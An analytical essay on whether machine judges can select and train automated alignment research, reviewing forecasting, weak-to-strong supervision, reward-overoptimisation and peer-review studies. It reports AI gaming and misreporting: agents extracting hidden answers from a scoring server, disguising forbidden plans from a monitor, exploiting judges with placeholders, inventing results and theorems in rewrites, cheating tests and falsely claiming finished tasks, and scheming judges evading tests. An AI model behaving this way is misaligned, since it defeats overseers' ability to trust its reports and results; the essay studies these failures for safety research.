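Small models can learn the task too, but the skill may not carry over to other fields. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on public leaderboards in language processing. It scored 77.1% on new pairs from that field, again counting only answers that were right in both orders, while GPT-5 scored 61.1%. On leaderboards from other fields, such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction, both models scored about 46%. A version trained to explain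 its answers reached 49%, but its explanations often became superficial. It sometimes justified a choice by calling one idea more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates.

The newest general models can estimate both the direction and the size of an effect. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose changes to working programs for eight machine learning competitions, then asked five models to predict the score after each change. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, predicting the right direction for 82% of the 269 changes. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.7 with the measured results (R² = 0.49). If predictions and results follow bell curves, the idea a judge ranks highest has, on average, a fraction of the best idea's advantage over the average idea equal to this correlation, or 70%. The study found no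 sign that models overrated their own ideas.

That 70% is probably too optimistic for a laboratory. Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the changes to make the score worse, to get a balanced sample. A laboratory's agents would all be trying to improve the score, so the differences between their changes would be smaller and harder to predict. Opus 5.5's R² also varied widely by task, from 0.94 for classifying toxic comments to 0.39 for identifying dog breeds.

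Bansal and colleagues also conclude that the models underestimate large effects, which would be another reason to expect machine judges to undervalue risky ideas, but their evidence doesn't support this. They point out that Opus 5.5's predictions rose by only 0.61 points for each point of real change. An uncertain forecaster should make cautious predictions, though, and for a well-calibrated one this slope would equal R², or 0.49 here. Opus 5.5's predictions were therefore slightly too bold, if anything.

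Records of earlier experiments improve a model's predictions more than extra reasoning does. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 such records from the same project. Across five projects, the average rank correlation between its predictions and the measured gains rose from 0.51 to 0.77. In one project, giving the model much more time to reason raised the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding the records and keeping the reasoning short raised it to 0.89. Wang and colleagues also had the model choose three of sixteen candidates, as a filter would. With the records, the gain lost by missing the best candidate fell by 58% on average. Records from other projects also helped, but improved the rankings less. A laboratory that keeps records of both its failed and successful experiments could therefore improve its judge without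 training it.

### Weak-to-strong supervision

When experiments are cheap and have a clear score, a laboratory can choose which ideas to pursue by testing them instead of predicting how well they will work. Wen, Qiu and colleagues did this in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* for weak-to-strong supervision, the alignment problem of training a strong model using labels from a weaker one. The problem is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The agents used a 0.5-billion-parameter model to train a 4-billion-parameter model to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

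The score was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Each term is accuracy on test questions, and the ceiling is the student's accuracy when trained on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that gets 75% right has a PGR of 0.75.

Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel. Each one proposed a method, trained models with it and sent the student's answers to a server, which returned the PGR. The agents shared their findings and code on a forum. Two researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in another five days, which Anthropic says cost about $18,000.

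People still influenced where the agents looked by giving each one a different, deliberately vague research direction. Without these directions, the agents soon crowded into a few approaches and made slower progress. The newsletter Import AI (2026) called setting the direction the only meaningful role left for people. But in early trials, agents did much worse when they started from a pool of detailed ideas that Claude had written in advance. Many of these ideas sounded principled but did not work, and the agents wasted computing time on them that they could have used elsewhere after the first bad results. A judge choosing from such a pool would also lack those early results.

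The best method also worked on mathematics and coding datasets that the agents had not used to develop it. Another method worked in mathematics but failed in coding, because it relied on the student already being fairly good at the task. Wen and colleagues then tried a third method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. It gained half a point, which was within the noise.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so they could ignore the weak teacher. In coding, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. They also extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing the answer to a single question and checking whether the PGR rose or fell. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit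 was extremely strict. Some methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also passed tests on harder questions, so Wen and colleagues recommend testing methods on entirely new datasets.

### Ten alignment failures

The study by Chen and colleagues, published in August 2026, made cheating harder. Their agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers and never saw the test questions. For each failure, such as deception or sycophancy, they had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once. The score for one benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

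closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 40%, rather than the ordinary average of 57%, and a method that failed to improve one of them would score zero. This discouraged agents from perfecting one easy benchmark and neglecting the rest. In Chen and colleagues' study, the best scores ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, which means exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. The best score for deception was 82%.

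Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent could not change its written description of a method after seeing the result. One monitor checked the code for forbidden data, and another checked that the code matched the paper.

For every failure, the top-ranked method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Some of these benchmarks closely resembled the originals. The one for power seeking used new games from the same collection. Petri was a more independent test. In this automated audit, one model invents scenarios designed to make another misbehave. The methods chosen for this test reduced the bad behaviour in nearly all of the audits, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The audit still relies on machine judgment, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran the conversations and scored them, but it judged how a model behaved rather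 than how promising a research idea sounded.

The improvements may have reduced the models' general ability in ways the safety scores did not show. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability, but their check could miss a drop of around ten percentage points. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in half of them. Each drop was within its margin of error, but ten drops out of ten would happen by chance only about one time in a thousand.

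In a newer comparison of human and machine ideas from the same project, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each, and tested them on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The setup was very different from that of Si and colleagues, who found what looks like the reverse. Here, the safety researchers submitted their ideas once and never saw any results, while the agents could learn from every attempt, and their winning method was the best of roughly 150. The agents' advantage may therefore come from fast trial and error rather than from better first ideas.

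Cheating was rarer than one might expect from the weak-to-strong project. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, although it could have missed others. Most of the 39 retrained the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. Others copied a benchmark's format into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewer wouldn't recognize it. Only one flagged attempt ranked in the top three for the failure it addressed, and none became a reported method.

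In a last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an audit covering all ten failures, while the released version scored 72%. This resembles the chain of agents that Bowkis and colleagues describe, in which each agent helps to align its successor. Sonnet 5 was optimising the audit score directly, so the 65% may overstate how well the training would work elsewhere.

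### Questions without a metric

In both projects, people decided what to measure. Chen and colleagues chose the ten failures, found several benchmarks for each, and checked samples of the questions and answers by hand. Using several benchmarks mattered, because the improvements did not generalise when agents optimised only one. Wen and colleagues expect that designing good tests will become the main bottleneck once agents can propose and run the experiments.

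A laboratory can partly test a metric by comparing it with another measure. Chen and colleagues found that audit results improved as benchmark scores rose, which suggests that the benchmarks measured something real. But someone first had to decide that the audit was a good standard. A judge choosing among a hundred agent-written proposals for new alignment benchmarks would also need to decide what standard to use, and running the proposals would not settle that.

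Weak-to-strong supervision has a similar problem. Researchers need correct labels to calculate performance gap recovered (PGR), but the method is meant for situations in which people cannot tell whether the stronger system is right. A high PGR on chatbot preferences is useful evidence, but researchers must judge whether the result will carry over to those situations, because they cannot measure PGR there.

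Other alignment failures have no benchmark yet, either because they are new or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Some may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each trial of a solution would be slow. Even with a good metric, a laboratory would again need a judge to choose a few solutions to try.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives an idea of how much agents depend on a clear score. It tested models and 24 human experts on eight machine learning problems. A separate agent wrote the code, so the test measured how well participants designed experiments and learned from the results. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same score as the best expert in less than half the computing time. The models mostly tuned or combined known methods. None of the model submissions that the researchers labelled introduced a component new to the literature, but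 none of the experts' submissions did either, so the tasks may not have called for one.

Jaffe and Sherburn then hid the scoring method on four of the problems and told the models only that a score existed. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts', and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four problems, the drops could be due to chance, and the experts never had to work without the score. The models usually built their own tests, but the older model's often predicted the real score poorly. These problems were still easier than much of alignment research, because a correct score existed and people had already picked them.

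## Selecting and training research against a judge's score

Researchers usually test a judge on papers or proposals that nobody chose or wrote to get high scores from it. But a laboratory that runs only the highest-scoring ideas selects ideas the judge overrates as well as good ones. If the laboratory trains a model to earn high scores, the model learns to write ideas that the judge overrates.

### What selection does to a judge's errors

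Suppose the quality of a laboratory's hundred ideas follows a bell curve, the judge's scores do too, and both are measured in standard deviations from the average. The top-scoring idea will then score about 2.5 on average. If the scores have a correlation of r with quality, the expected quality of that idea is only

r × 2.5

and the rest of its score is error in its favour. The table applies this to two measured correlations between machine judges and experts: 0.35, the most that any judge reached in the study by Bao and colleagues, and 0.59, which GPT-6 Astra reached in the study by Liu and colleagues.

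| Correlation with quality | Quality of top-scoring idea | Average quality of top five | Chance that the top five include the best idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a lottery) | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.7 | about 20% |
| 0.59 | 1.5 | 1.2 | about 40% |
| 1 (a perfect judge) | 2.5 | 2.0 | 100% |

Even the weaker judge is far better than choosing ideas at random. Improving the judge helps much more than generating more ideas. A laboratory using a judge with a correlation of 0.35 would need more than 50,000 ideas to find one as good as the 0.59 judge would find among a hundred. But "quality" here means only the experts' opinion, which is what the two studies measured. Si and colleagues found that experts' early ratings barely predicted how ideas were rated after people carried them out.

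The calculation also assumes that the judge's errors follow a bell curve and are independent from one idea to the next. An error that affects all hundred ideas equally doesn't change the ranking, but one that affects only some of them makes it less accurate. Suppose 20 of the ideas are written in a style that earns an extra standard deviation from the 0.59 judge. About three of the top five will then come from those 20, instead of one, and the average quality of the top five will fall from 1.2 to about 1.1. That loss is small, but if the 20 ideas also share an assumption, most of the laboratory's projects could now fail together.

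Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose one idea in a hundred, on average, contains something that raises its score by five standard deviations regardless of its quality. This lowers the judge's pairwise accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so an ordinary test would probably miss it. Yet a batch of a hundred will contain at least one such idea 63% of the time, and when it does, one will nearly always get the top score. The expected quality of the winner falls from 1.5 to about 0.65.

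### How far optimisation can go

Experiments with reward models show that too much optimisation can make results worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton let a fixed "gold" model stand in for people and trained other reward models on its preferences. They then optimised answers against the trained models and checked the results with the gold one. They measured the strength of the optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence K, which says how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. Picking the best of n answers gives K = ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 3.6 for the best of a hundred. With d = √K, the gold score followed

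R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The score rises until d reaches α/2β and then falls. In the bell-curve calculation, more selection always helps a little, so this decline suggests that real judges make worse errors at the extremes. When the model writing the answers was larger, it gained less from optimisation but over-optimised by about the same amount.

The amount of human feedback behind a judge also limits the gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a ceiling for answers whose quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ:

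gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

M is the number of labelled comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. With plenty of labels, the ceiling for the best of 100 ideas is 2.7σ, just above the 2.5 calculated above. If the laboratory has only 1,000 comparisons and p is 1%, the ceiling stops rising at about the best of 55, and generating more ideas than that only adds chances for the judge to be wrong.

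Adding labels raises the maximum gain slowly. Aouad and colleagues trained small reward models on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. The maximum gain grew roughly in proportion to √(ln M), which increases by only 40% over that range. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest model's results about equally well, so the experiment is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. The labels also came from a 70-billion-parameter model rather than from people.

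### Training a model to win comparisons

Tong and colleagues tried this kind of training on research ideas. They trained Scientific Thinker, a model that reads a paper's title and abstract and proposes a follow-up. The rewards came from Scientific Judge, which had learned to predict citations. Scientific Thinker wrote eight ideas for each of 4,000 highly cited papers from 2025. The judge compared each idea with the other seven, and the idea's reward was the share of these comparisons it won.

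This tournament avoids score compression because the judge has to choose a winner every time. But 28 comparisons always produce 28 wins, so the average reward is one half however good the ideas are, and a laboratory can't tell from the reward whether its ideas are improving.

After training, the 30-billion-parameter version beat its starting model on 81.5% of 200 test papers and on 83.0% of another 200 from later in the year. A panel of three language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) decided these wins by voting on which idea was better, and nobody carried out any of the ideas. The panel had no part in the training, so the wins can't come only from quirks of one small judge. However, the panel was given the same question as the judge, in the same words, about which paper would have more citations. The panel had picked the more-cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time, but those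 papers weren't written by a model trained to win the comparison.

Nearly three-quarters of Scientific Thinker's improvement over 50% did not depend on training the judge on citations. In a control experiment, the researchers used the judge's starting model, before citation training, to give the rewards, and Scientific Thinker still won 73.0% of the comparisons. Training against any sensible judge may teach a model to write clearer and more specific ideas. Or perhaps language models give high scores to similar features, and Scientific Thinker learned to produce them.

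One of the published examples supports the second explanation. The original paper argued that a common training method narrows the range of solutions a model explores. Scientific Thinker proposed a bonus for unusual but promising solutions, and all three evaluators preferred this to the starting model's idea. Gemini preferred it partly because it was "more elegant, better-branded". Both models were told to write an abstract like that of a typical paper, so both abstracts describe successful experiments that never took place. Training a judge on finished papers doesn't teach it to discount such results, so rewarding a model with that judge's score encourages the model to invent impressive ones.

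Tong and colleagues also did little to restrain the optimisation. The usual safeguard is a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model, which they weighted at 0.001 for Scientific Thinker and 0.03 for the judge. Expert ratings of ideas from successive stages of training would show whether quality kept rising or peaked and then fell.

### How models exploit a judge

In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose research ideas, and it learned to cheat. The model saw a research question taken from an accepted conference paper and received a reward if a judge decided that its idea matched the paper's. It learned to write ideas that were very long, vague or full of irrelevant detail. It also learned to replace the idea with a placeholder such as "... the answer part ...". The judge, which could see the real abstract, filled in the missing idea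 while reasoning, then gave the reward because that idea matched the abstract well.

Finished papers can also be rewritten to raise a judge's score. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had language models rewrite 60 ICLR submissions, at about 25 cents per rewrite. The rewriting model received the paper, a machine review of it and instructions to get a higher score, but could not run new experiments. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting model and reviewing model.

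Baumann and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to style, since the edits added 78% more hedging words and 45% more emphasis words than they removed. But when they read five papers that had gained at least a point, they also found invented content. One paper had a new set of experimental results with made-up numbers, and another had a new theorem without a proof. The researchers did not have people rescore the papers, so some of the gain may reflect clearer writing. But each paper was rewritten only once, whereas training repeats the process thousands of times and keeps whatever raises the score.

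The rewrites also made the papers more alike, raising the average similarity between their abstracts and introductions by 6.5%. If a laboratory's agents all revised their proposals for the same judge, the proposals might become harder for both people and the judge to tell apart.

### How alike machine reviewers are

Using a different model as a second judge would catch these tricks if the two models made different mistakes. But the rewrites by OpenAI's models also raised scores from Claude Sonnet 4.5, though by less than they raised scores from OpenAI's own models. Baumann and colleagues argue that this is a basic difference between machine and human review, because machine reviewers' errors are concentrated in a few similar models, while human reviewers' errors are spread over many people and partly cancel out. A trick that works on one human reviewer may fail on the next.

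The researchers measured how similar reviews were by converting each one into a list of numbers that represents its content and wording, then comparing the lists on a scale where identical reviews score 1. Machine reviews of the same paper scored 0.882, against 0.811 for human reviews. The gap was wider for the weaknesses and questions alone, at 0.835 against 0.658. Machine reviews of different papers also resembled one another, partly because they reused stock phrases such as "How does the method handle", which appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers.

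These differences are probably larger than they would be in practice, because every machine reviewer had the same instructions. Among 75,800 real reviews from ICLR 2026, those that a detector labelled as entirely machine-written were only 4.1% more similar across papers than the rest. Similar wording also doesn't prove that two reviews make the same points, although Kim and colleagues found that machine reviewers repeat one another's criticisms far more often than human reviewers do.

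The scores are more revealing. On the 60 papers, GPT-5.1's scores had a correlation of 0.49 with Claude's, while two human reviewers' scores had a correlation of only 0.14. The machine scores had an average correlation of 0.15 with the human ones, so a model predicted a human reviewer about as well as another person did. If the two models had nothing in common except what people also respond to, we could estimate the correlation between them from their separate correlations with people:

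0.26 × 0.12 / 0.14 ≈ 0.2

The observed 0.49 suggests that the models share something that human reviewers do not, perhaps a bias or an ability to notice real strengths and weaknesses that hurried reviewers miss. All of these figures are rough because the sample is small.

Machine-written reviews at ICLR predicted acceptance less well than human ones. Among 8,015 papers with both kinds of review, an accepted paper had a higher average human score than a rejected paper 82.2% of the time. The figure was 71.0% for machine-written reviews and 88.4% for all reviews together. Baumann and colleagues treat the machine reviews' weaker prediction as a practical drawback of relying on similar models.

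The comparison overstates the machine judges' disadvantage. Most papers had more human reviews than machine ones, and averaging more scores reduces noise. Among papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the gap shrank by more than half, with figures of 79.8% and 75.1%. People had also submitted the machine reviews under their own names, and some of them may have chosen the score themselves. The area chairs saw all the reviews before deciding, which helps to explain why the combined scores predicted best.

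### Several unlike judges

The obvious defence is to ask several different models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how much this helps with nine models from seven developers. Their task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel contains about as much independent information as

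k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

separate judges. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar models could exceed 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, although independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. On three sets of questions, the panel beat its best member once, by 0.2 percentage points, and lost to it twice.

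Newer and more accurate models can make even more similar errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two chatbot answers. They were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were worth 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker open-weight models to a panel of frontier models provided more independent information. On one dataset, an eleven-model mixture was worth 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone. On a second, harder dataset, the mixture did best.

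In the selection calculation, suppose a laboratory averages the scores of three judges that each have a correlation of 0.59 with quality. If their errors were independent, the expected quality of the top-scoring research idea would rise from 1.5 to 2.0. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, it would rise only to 1.6, and even an unlimited number of such judges could not raise it above about 1.75. Nobody has measured the correlation between judges' errors on alignment proposals, and it could be higher or lower than for chatbot answers.

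Using several judges may still help against deliberate gaming, because a trick has to work on more of them. Aouad and colleagues note that earlier studies reduced over-optimisation by combining reward models or by using cautious estimates of the reward. Eisenstein and colleagues, who ran one of those studies, concluded that combining reward models does not eliminate the problem.

Salimi and colleagues instead gave several copies of one model different roles. Two copies analysed how an idea matched the original paper and debated their findings, and a third gave the verdict. On 177 examples that seven experts had labelled, 85% of the ideas a single judge rewarded deserved it, compared with all of those the three-part judge rewarded. However, the three-part judge rewarded only 30% of the ideas that deserved it. This strictness can make sense in training, where a missed reward mostly slows the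 model down but a false one teaches it to exploit the judge's mistakes. It would be a serious drawback in a filter, because the laboratory would lose seven out of every ten good proposals.

Rewarding a model for matching a published paper prevents empty claims from scoring well, but it also limits what the model can learn, because a better idea that differs from the paper earns nothing. Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may favour proposals that resemble well-known work.

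### Fresh labels and held-out checks

The perfect result on the 177 examples gives only limited reassurance. If the judge rewarded 30% of the deserving ideas and no others, it rewarded at most 53 of the examples. Even with no mistakes among those 53, the true error rate could be above 5%, enough for a model in training to find and exploit. The researchers had also tried over fifty sets of instructions for the judge and used the same examples to measure their improvements. The same calculation applies to choosing the best of many judges on a fixed test as to choosing the best of many ideas, so the chosen judge's result was probably partly luck. The examples also came from past training runs, so they cannot include tricks that no model has yet discovered.

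Fresh expert labels address this last problem if they cover the ideas the judge currently scores highest. Aouad and colleagues' ceiling assumes that researchers choose which comparisons to label without knowing anything about the answers' quality. Labelling the judge's current favourites might therefore improve on the slow growth they found, which they list as an open question. Even a small set of labels can expose mistakes that several judges share. Hossain and colleagues used 100 labelled examples to choose between a simple majority vote and more elaborate ways of combining judges, and they chose the majority vote on all eight outside datasets.

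A laboratory could use the selection calculation to detect when its judge's scores become unreliable. Suppose the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.59 with expert ratings on a random sample of proposals, and the twenty proposals it scores highest average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. Experts who don't know the scores should then rate those twenty about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean on average, give or take 0.35. If the experts' average is only 0.5, the judge is overrating these proposals by more than its ordinary errors can explain, and the laboratory should stop optimising against it. Repeating the test during training would show when training begins to exploit the judge's errors.

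Salimi and colleagues did have experts rate the final ideas, which answered 30 open research questions supplied by doctoral students. The experts didn't know which system had written each idea. The trained model averaged 3.43 out of 5 for novelty and 3.38 for effectiveness, compared with 2.83 and 2.93 for its starting model, while feasibility fell slightly, from 3.29 to 3.13. Some of the gain may come from selection, because the trained model wrote ten ideas for each question and submitted the one it rated most novel. Still, the experts had no part in the reward, so their ratings are better evidence of improvement than Scientific Thinker's wins, which were judged by a panel of language models.

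Such a check works only while it stays separate from the training. In the weak-to-strong experiments, agents extracted correct answers from a scoring server meant to hide them. Researchers can accidentally leak the same kind of information if they adjust the judge after each round of expert ratings and then use the same ratings to show that it has improved. The laboratory would need new proposals, and preferably new experts, for each independent check.

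## Arguments for and against relying on machine judgment in automated alignment

Fresh expert ratings can reveal that a model has learned to exploit its judge, but only if the experts can recognise good research. Bowkis and colleagues argue that experts often can't do this on some of the most important alignment tasks. Their argument covers the whole plan in which each generation of agents helps to align the next. Even well-meaning agents and careful people, they argue, could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong.

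### The argument step by step

The plan has to produce an overall safety assessment that is calibrated as well as reassuring. If developers give each of twenty agents a 5% chance of scheming, about one should turn out to be scheming. An estimate of 5% is dangerous if the true figure is 40%.

Bowkis and colleagues then argue that nobody can produce such an assessment without doing several tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One is interpreting measurements. Researchers test honesty in artificial situations or study small, deliberately misaligned models, and then have to judge how much the results reveal about a more powerful system. Another is combining the results of many studies that may share the same mistakes. A third is steering a body of research, which means judging whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough.

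The paper mentions steering only in a footnote, and its evidence that human judgment is flawed comes mostly from the history of science, in which whole fields have rejected well-supported ideas or spent years on unproductive ones. In TASTE's measurements from alignment research, researchers working alone hardly agreed on which proposals were better. This looks more like noise than a shared mistake, although noise could hide a shared mistake. Boudreau and colleagues' finding that grant evaluators marked down the most novel proposals is better evidence of a systematic flaw, but it comes from medicine and depends on statistical adjustments. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that human judgment is systematically flawed when used to steer alignment research.

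If this is true, agents that learn from human judgment will also learn its flaws, and reviewers with the same flaws won't notice the resulting errors.

### Ten studies with one assumption

Mistakes in combining evidence can make an assessment wrong even when every study in it is sound by its own standards. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent is not scheming. Suppose each study has a probability of 0.2 of clearing an agent that really is scheming. If the studies' errors are independent, the probability that all ten wrongly clear it is

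0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001

or one in ten million. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same assumption, that this assumption has a probability of 0.1 of being false, and that every study misleads if it is. The probability that all ten mislead is then about 0.1, a million times higher. Checking the studies one at a time would not reveal the difference. If each study also misleads with a probability of 0.11 when the assumption is true, its overall error rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11, which is still about 0.2.

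Suppose the developers initially put the chance that the agent is scheming at 50%, and the studies always clear a harmless agent. After ten favourable results, developers who treat the studies as independent would put the chance of scheming at one in ten million. The correct figure is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. Ninety more favourable studies that rely on the same assumption would leave it at about 9%, but one favourable study that doesn't rely on it, with the same error rate of 0.2, would reduce it to about 2%.

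The example shows why steering matters to the safety assessment. Scoring proposals one at a time does not inherently favor the study that avoids the shared assumption. A machine judge may even score that study lower if it has learned from past ratings that good proposals build on the accepted theory.

In the example from Bowkis and colleagues, the shared assumption is the persona selection model, which explains an AI system's behaviour by the character it has learned to play. Other connections are harder to see, because every pair of studies in a group may look independent even though the group as a whole is not. Connections can also appear suddenly. If an agent learns to manipulate its own training, all the studies that ruled this out will fail together.

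Developers could ask an agent to pick a few key papers, which would leave fewer connections to work out. But they would then have to trust the agent's choices, so the machine judge would be filtering the safety evidence as well as the research ideas.

### Why errors in machine-made research may be harder to spot

Bowkis and colleagues expect people to catch a smaller share of the errors in agents' research than in human research. One reason is that training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the rest. Suppose an agent's work contains 80 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 20 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. They will find 74 and miss 26. If training then removes errors in proportion to how often reviewers catch them, 8 obvious and 18 subtle ones will remain. Reviewers will now find only 9 and miss 17. The work has improved, but by less than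 the fall from 74 to 9 suggests, and reviewers now catch about a third of the errors instead of three-quarters. Human researchers also learn to please reviewers, so the same thing happens in their work, but to a lesser degree.

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal its purpose to the model under test. Models can infer who wrote a text from subtle clues, so they may recognise a test from details that a human reviewer wouldn't check.

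The volume of machine-made research adds to the difficulty. Reviewers with more to read will probably check each paper less carefully, and there will be more possible connections between studies to check. Agents that share training data and weights may also make similar mistakes, much as Kim and colleagues' machine reviewers repeated one another's criticisms. Eventually, agents might propose solutions that depend on concepts no person can follow. If agents design the metrics as well as the methods, a flaw in one metric will affect every later study that optimises against it.

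Current models make serious errors on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished a task in 29% of samples. But people caught those errors, so the figures show that agents make mistakes, not how many mistakes reviewers miss. To measure that, researchers would need to plant errors. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team, with AI assistance, tries to find them.

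### Why alignment cannot rely on trial and error

Physicists' judgment was also poor at times, yet physics progressed because experiments exposed the mistakes. This works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. In alignment, the decisive test may be deployment, so developers may discover only after a disaster that their safety assessment was too optimistic.

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must perform the hard-to-supervise tasks reliably at the first attempt, and they describe two ways to train agents to do so. The first is to train them on similar tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over. For example, an agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become better at designing new ones. But if those tests don't measure honesty well, the training won't teach the agent what honesty looks like. The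 second is scalable oversight, in which people use AI help to supervise work they could not assess alone, often by breaking a hard question into easier ones. Some of these easier questions will still need difficult judgments, and there is no good existing method for recombining answers whose errors are correlated.

This argument applies more strongly to safety assessments than to most decisions about which research to pursue. If a machine judge selects a poor training method, the laboratory wastes some computing power and may discover the mistake when the results are disappointing. Steering mistakes are dangerous when they leave a gap in the evidence, such as failing to test the assumption behind ten reassuring studies, because the missing experiment can't produce a result that would reveal the mistake.

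### The case for trying anyway

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Carlsmith argued that developers should try extremely hard to automate alignment research, despite the many ways it could fail. Making superintelligent AI safe may take an enormous amount of work, and people probably won't have time to do it without AI help unless developers slow down considerably.

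His goal is what Leike called an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI system that can safely do every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Carlsmith argues that this is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, since people who could build an aligned superintelligence unaided could also build the research system first and then use its help. This indirect route might work even if people would fail on their own. People could still supervise the system, for example by reviewing its work as it appears and intervening when they find a problem.

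The comparison is persuasive, but it doesn't show how people could recognise an alignment MVP when they have built one. Carlsmith treats evaluation as a main obstacle, along with scheming and a shortage of time and resources. He distinguishes between evaluating an output, such as a paper, and evaluating the process that produced it. An expert can evaluate a paper by reading it, perhaps with AI help. He suspects that this help has limits, because it is hard to imagine ordinary online workers assessing new research in string theory, however much assistance they get. To evaluate the process, researchers can study how the AI was trained, what happens inside it and how it behaves on tasks where they can check the answers. People trust a calculator with long multiplications in this second way, without checking each answer, because they know that calculators get checkable answers right.

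A laboratory can evaluate a machine judge's outputs by having researchers read proposals and decide whether their scores are fair. It can also evaluate the judging process by testing the judge on old proposals with known results, or by checking whether scores change when the wording does. With hundreds of new proposals a week, researchers could check only a small share of the scores, so the laboratory's trust would have to rest mostly on its evaluation of the process.

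That trust requires the judge's skill to carry over from checked tasks to unchecked ones. The skill did not carry over for the small model trained by Mule and colleagues or for the AI reviewers at Agents4Science. A scheming judge would be a worse problem, because it could behave well whenever it recognised a test. Carlsmith thinks getting good research out of a scheming AI would probably require strong methods for evaluating its outputs.

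He is more optimistic than Bowkis and colleagues about empirical research. Some tasks only require raising a numerical score, and he thinks people have a good record of assessing what he calls normal science, where they check whether a hypothesis fits the data or a proof is correct. He expects more trouble with conceptual research, which people have to assess by "just thinking about it", as they do in philosophy. He proposes automating empirical alignment research first, then using it to test and improve the methods for evaluating everything else.

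The main disagreement is over how much hidden judgment empirical work involves. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even an agent searching for a model's weaknesses must decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret the results. Chen and colleagues' results support Carlsmith's view in cases where people have already chosen a good metric, but nobody has yet shown that agents can reliably choose the problems and metrics.

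### Is alignment research unusually hard to assess?

Most of what makes a paper good is no harder to assess in alignment than in other fields. Reviewers can check its code, statistics and reasoning, and they can guess how much further work it will inspire. They can also test whether a monitoring method catches sabotage under the conditions its designers assume. Judging whether those conditions will hold for a much more powerful system is unusually hard. For example, the early papers on AI control clearly created a new area of research, but nobody knows whether that research will prevent a disaster.

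Other fields also have to judge research by early signs of success. A company training an AI system to design drugs can't wait for a clinical trial after every training step, so it has a commercial reason to find better ways of judging research, which could also help alignment. Carlsmith takes some comfort from this but notes that the improvements might come too late if AI research speeds up first.

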